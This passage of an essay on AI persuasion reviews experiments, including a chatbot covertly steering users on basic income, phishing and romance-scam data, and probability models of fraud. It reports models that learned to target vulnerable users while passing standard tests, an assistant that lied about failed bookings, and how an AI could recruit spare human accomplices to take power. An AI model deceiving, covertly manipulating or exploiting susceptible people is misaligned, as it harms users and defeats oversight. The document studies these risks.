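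That last result seems to conflict with the Science study, in which telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. The subject probably matters too. An advocate can find plenty of true facts to support either side of a housing policy, but few to support a false conspiracy theory, and so has to make some up.

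These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that an AI has to exploit a person's hidden irrationalities to manipulate them. It can mislead people who respond sensibly to what they hear, as the fund manager in the earlier example misled a perfectly coherent investor by showing her only his winning investments. Checking the claims protects people against this, but moodiness and inconsistency offer no obvious protection.

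People may also argue back less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Many of them thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. That is a sensible reason not to argue, but it also means that the AI's claims go unchallenged.

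### Tailoring messages to the person

Personal information has so far made chatbots only a little more persuasive, although Harari's warning about systems that know people better than they know themselves implies that it should help much more. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, this information made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

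Other studies disagree about whether tailoring helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly better than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that tailored appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a manipulator who misjudges someone may do better with a generic appeal. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a result more favourable to tailoring, in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

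Demographic facts may be the wrong information for tailoring a message. Park and colleagues found that these facts barely improved predictions of people's survey answers, whereas a long interview helped a good deal. People also reveal information about themselves as they talk to a chatbot. If someone objects that a policy is too expensive, the chatbot can answer that objection without being given the person's age or party. In the Science study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, although Argyle and her colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

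Few experiments have tested a chatbot over more than one conversation with the same person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models had access to earlier conversations or to answers from an initial survey, and this changed how people sought advice and shared information. If people tell a personalised assistant more about themselves, it may later gain more influence than these short experiments could detect, but nobody has shown that yet.

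### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades, but not immediately. The figures below cover different topics and use different measures, so they show the decline only roughly.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental chatbot praising social media | 3 weeks | about 60% |
| GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
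| Chatbots on election candidates | More than a month | about a third |
| Several leading models on British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from the debater experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over humans shrank to 1.5 points. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the size of their donations. The figure for candidates is from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

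Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. But to maintain the change in opinion beyond that, a campaign would have to keep talking to people. A fraudster doesn't have this problem, because he keeps the money even if the victim later changes her mind.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could make people more confident. If that holds more widely, an AI can more easily create doubt than commitment, which would help a manipulator who only wants people to hesitate.

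### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight more weeks.

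One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used only an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but ended with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and conversations about jobs or money can easily lead to it.

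Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect is equivalent to about 1 percentage point and the open effect to about 21. The true covert effect could be zero, or as much as 3.7 points.

An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The covert chatbot did poorly at both. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up, but 40% of users still never saw a mention.

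The covert chatbot's effect was weak only partly because some people never heard its argument. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, which is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise its arguments heard more than twice as many as those who gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more. One likely reason for the weak effect is that the covert arguments were brief. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

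The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the covert chatbot, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey and had had time to fade. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those the arguments reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is only suggestive, because people who talk about money just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

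Although this chatbot was restrained, its users were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary version to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would risk losing more customers.

### What averages hide

These averages don't show how reliably an AI could change a particular person's mind. The closest figure comes from the debater experiments, where 48% of participants who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. So even the AI, the strongest persuader, left about half of these participants unconvinced. Some of the 48% had probably started near the middle of the scale, and a few might have changed their answer without any conversation.

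The petition experiments suggest a lower rate for actions. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. If the conversations put nobody off signing, the AI changed what about 20 people in 100 did, and the other 80 either would have signed anyway or still didn't sign. If the conversations did put some people off, the AI must have won over more than 20, but the average can't show how many.

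Two persuaders with similar average effects can also affect individuals differently. Costello and his colleagues found that models could substantially raise or lower average belief in conspiracies, but that arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in individuals' beliefs.

Comparing groups of people shows only part of how susceptibility varies from person to person. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and his colleagues examined, including groups defined by age, politics and personality. The lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But a group's average hides the differences between its members, just as a whole sample's does. To measure one person's susceptibility, researchers would have to test that person repeatedly with different messages.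 Such tests might also show whether the same people are persuadable on every topic, which would be useful to a manipulator choosing targets.

### From paid volunteers to real targets

Sceptics can point out that people rarely give a chatbot the chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real campaigns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks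 that influence will be harder to achieve outside experiments.

This is a strong argument about mass politics. The most realistic experiment found by far the smallest effect, even though the researchers chose an easy topic and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the argument is weaker for other kinds of manipulation. Millions of people already ask chatbots about money, health and relationships, so an assistant with a hidden aim in those areas wouldn't need anyone to bring up politics. In Sabour's experiment, assistants with a hidden aim moved participants to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases, although the purchases were imaginary.

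The experiments also tested much weaker methods than a determined manipulator could use. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant session, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade. The reward system in the Science study learned from results, but only about what worked on people in general during one short conversation. The adversaries in the reward tasks learned what worked on one particular person over 100 choices, but none of these studies trained an AI to do that over months. Hackenburg and his colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or just replace what had faded. The covert experiment suggests that the effects of brief mentions don't add up, but the effects of months of long conversations with a trusted adviser might.

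Velez and his colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could catch it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for changes in the answers. This should work well against a company that steers all its users towards one policy. It would probably miss a chatbot that behaved normally with everyone except one central banker, unless the auditors could read her conversations.

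## How reliable does a manipulator need to be?

A manipulator who needs only one person out of many can succeed even if almost every attempt fails. Most fraud works this way. Fraudsters make many attempts with little money or effort, concentrate on the people most likely to respond, and rarely suffer when someone refuses. Human variability gives little protection against this. It does hinder plans that need several particular people to keep cooperating, which can fail even when each person is likely to cooperate.

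### Many attempts and long chains

Suppose a fraudster has a 5% chance of deceiving any one bank clerk. If the fraudster tries 60 clerks, the chance that they all resist is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of deceiving at least one is about 95%.

Suppose a plan needs ten particular people to cooperate, and the manipulator has a 90% chance of persuading each one. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance overall, the manipulator would need about a 99.5% chance with each person.

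Failed attempts can also expose the manipulator. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the plan. An attempt can succeed (probability p), fail and raise the alarm (probability (1 − p)d), or fail quietly, in which case the manipulator tries someone else. Quiet failures leave the situation unchanged, so the chance of succeeding before the alarm is:

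p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and 10% of failures raise the alarm (d), the chance of succeeding before the alarm is raised is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. If only 1% of failures raise the alarm, it is about 84%. Doubling p to 10% while leaving d at 10% would raise the chance only to about 53%, so a manipulator may gain more from being discreet than from being more persuasive.

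The example with d at 10% is fairly realistic for a large company. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees who each received up to eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails and reported about 9%. An attacker who approached them one at a time and had to stop at the first report would have had a little under a 40% chance of getting a click first.

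Real attackers can email everyone at once. Only about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If a single click does the damage immediately, an attacker who emails 60 people together may succeed before anyone can react, however many report it. A plan that takes months gives people much more time to report it.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that people decide independently, that the manipulator never runs out of targets, and that p stays the same. A shared safeguard breaks the first assumption. If there is a 30% chance that a bank's software will block every false payment, the fraudster's chance of success can't exceed 70%, however many attempts they make.

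Warnings can also limit the value of further attempts. Suppose p starts at 5%, but each failure makes the remaining targets more careful and cuts p by a tenth of its current value. Even with unlimited attempts, the fraudster's chance of succeeding at least once is then only about 40%.

However, the manipulator can learn from failure too. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed ten simulated phishing emails that a Californian health organisation sent to 19,789 employees over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Sixty independent attempts at the lower rate would give about a 66% chance of at least one click, and ten at the higher rate would give about a 97% chance.

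Training employees made much less difference than the choice of email. Ho and colleagues found that people who received training after clicking had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than people who received none. Lain and colleagues found that voluntary training made people slightly more likely to fall for later emails. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But the lowest rate came in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignoring their email, and at least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point.

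Warnings attached to suspicious emails worked better. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, the group that saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group that saw a short warning 1,427 times, and the group that saw a detailed one 1,289 times.

Dependence between people can also help a manipulator. If the ten people in the earlier example all follow the same leader, persuading the leader may be enough, and the chance of success could be as high as 90% instead of 35%.

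### Finding the easiest targets

Some people are easier to deceive than others, and a manipulator who can find them needs fewer attempts. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have a 50% chance of falling for a long investment scam, and nobody else would fall for it. If a fraudster tries the scam on everyone, 1% of his attempts succeed.

He could instead begin with a harmless-looking text message. Suppose he uses the replies to pick out 80% of the susceptible people, but also mistakenly picks out 5% of the others. He then tries the scam on only 650 people, of whom 160 are susceptible, and about 12% of his attempts succeed. If one failed scam in ten raises the alarm, and nobody reports the first text, his chance of succeeding before the alarm is raised increases from 9% to 58%.

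Romance-baiting gangs do something similar. Their workers befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. The workers screen people for money, loneliness and lack of scepticism, and drop those who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. This screening raises p in the formula. The workers also move promising targets to private messaging apps, away from the safeguards of dating sites and social media, which lowers d.

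AI can already do part of this work. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages and draft replies. The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI posing as human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the humans persuaded 18%.

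That is a difference of about six people. The humans were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. So the experiment is weak evidence that AI would outperform a real scammer, but it suggests that AI can maintain a false identity for a week and then get people to do a small favour.

Automated target selection is older than ChatGPT. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a program that Seymour and Tully presented in 2018. The program identified valuable targets who seemed likely to fall for phishing, then wrote messages based on their social media posts. Between 30% and 66% of its targets clicked.

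A model can learn to single out susceptible people when nobody has asked it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of the users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

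Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change, probably because the test questions contained none of the details that triggered the bad behaviour. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful examples from a booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk them out of booking.

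The users in these experiments were simulated, and their descriptions made the susceptible ones easier to recognise than real people might be. If the same thing happened in a real product, an auditor could look for it by reading conversations. A random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one with a user from the susceptible 2%.

### Cheap attempts and large losses

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI-written phishing. It tested about 7,700 people at a university. For the personalised emails, a program searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message based on that. The last column of the table assumes that people respond independently.

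| Type of email | Share of people who clicked | Emails needed for a 95% chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 76 |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 29 |
| Personalised by a human | 24.2% | 11 |

Human-written personalised emails were more than twice as effective as AI-written ones, but the AI-written ones cost only about 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click. If a fraudster paid someone $2 to write each email, a click would cost about $8. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models without much tuning, so they regard their results as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

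*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher click rates in an experiment with 101 participants. Fully automated personalised emails had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. The university study is a better guide to large campaigns because it tested many more people in their normal surroundings.

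Most frauds require the victim to do more than click. Among the employees Lain and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of clicks led to something more dangerous, such as entering a password, but none of these actions involved sending money. Official figures show how much fraudsters earn from people who do send money.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints of internet crime and $20.9 billion in losses. The FBI linked 22,364 of those complaints and $893 million of the losses to AI. The true figures for AI may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it.

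Organisations, like individuals, fall for fraud. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated email account to get a company to send them money, often with a false invoice. Losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. That average loss would pay for about four million emails at 3 cents each. Real frauds have other costs, and companies that lose little may not complain, which would raise the average, but a fraudster could still make a profit even if nearly every attempt failed.

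The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that people reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025. This total includes some of the FBI's complaints, so it can't be added to the FBI's total. The FTC attributes much of the recent growth in reported losses to more people losing at least $100,000. It estimates that fraud, including unreported cases, may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

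Fraudsters can keep trying partly because few people report them. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies. People who ignore a scam message have even less reason to complain. A complaint also may not stop the fraudster, especially one abroad, where the FTC finds legal action difficult and expensive. For this kind of fraud, d may therefore be well below 1%.

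These figures show that fraud is profitable, but they don't measure how often it succeeds, because nobody counts all the failed attempts. Fraud can be profitable even if most people resist it.

### What makes a target hard

Requiring a second approval can make a company much harder to defraud. If each of two clerks independently approves 5% of false invoices, both approve only 0.25%. The table shows the chance that this and other plans succeed before the alarm, assuming the manipulator can keep trying with new invoices or new people, and people who have agreed to help don't change their minds.

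| What the plan needs | 10% of failures raise the alarm | 1% of failures raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One person (5% chance with each) | 34% | 84% |
| Two approvals of the same invoice (5% each) | 2% | 20% |
| Any ten people (5% each) | 0.002% | 18% |
| Any ten people (90% each) | 90% | 99% |

A second approval helps much less if the second clerk trusts the first. If she passes half of the false invoices he has approved, the fraudster's chance in the 10% column rises from 2% to 20%.

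A manipulator with a 90% chance of persuading each person is very likely to succeed if it needs any ten people, but has only a 35% chance if it needs ten particular people and has one attempt at each. A manipulator who needs a particular person also can't choose someone susceptible. In the health organisation that Ho and colleagues studied, 44% of employees clicked on none of the phishing emails in eight months, and the person the manipulator needs might be one of them.

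People who talk to one another are harder to deceive as a group. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees of a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. The company could then warn the other employees.

Some organisations also limit what a manipulator can do after deceiving one person. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the university phishing researchers work, recommends planning for attackers to eventually get into some accounts. If a stolen password gives access to only one clerk's files, an attacker who wants the company's money has to deceive other people too, so the attack needs several lapses instead of one.

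Even criminals who automate most of their work are careful with valuable targets. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that junior workers hand victims over to senior specialists when it is time to take their money, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. The researchers expect humans to keep handling this final step even if AI takes over the earlier conversations, though that may change if AI becomes more reliable than the specialists.

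### One lapse or steady cooperation

More time helps a manipulator who needs one lapse but hurts one who needs steady cooperation. We can see how noise affects this by comparing two hypothetical populations that say yes equally often on average. In the noisy one, everyone has the same chance of saying yes each time they are asked. In the consistent one, some people always say yes and the rest always say no.

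| Plan | Average chance of a yes | Success with noisy people | Success with consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive any one of 60 people, with one attempt each | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Deceive one named person, with 60 attempts | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Get ten named people to comply ten times each | 99% | 37% | 90% |

Noise in human behavior makes no difference when a manipulator can succeed with any one of many people. It makes a specific person more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and it protects people only when the manipulator needs steady cooperation.

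Real employees resemble the noisy population more than the consistent one, at least when they read email. Ho and colleagues found that 9.7% of employees had clicked on a phishing email after one month, and 56% after eight. If clicks had been independent, the eight-month figure would have been about 64%. If the same people had always been the easiest to fool, it would have stayed close to the 31% who fell for the most effective email. Lain and colleagues found a similar result, in which 32% clicked at least once, compared with about 37% if clicks had been independent. Some of this variation probably follows a pattern, since one person may be tempted by an email about holidays and another by one about a traffic ticket, but an attacker who keeps changing the subject benefits either way.

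Elkus's argument about friction is therefore strongest against plans that depend on many people for a long time, such as an AI taking power through human accomplices. Even then, the AI could recruit spares. If it needs ten helpers and each has a 90% chance of doing the job, recruiting thirteen raises its chance of having enough from 35% to 97%. Each extra helper is another person who might confess, but if that risk is 2% per person, the chance that nobody confesses falls only from 82% to 77%. Spares don't help with a step that only one person can perform, such as signing an order that is legally reserved for a particular official.
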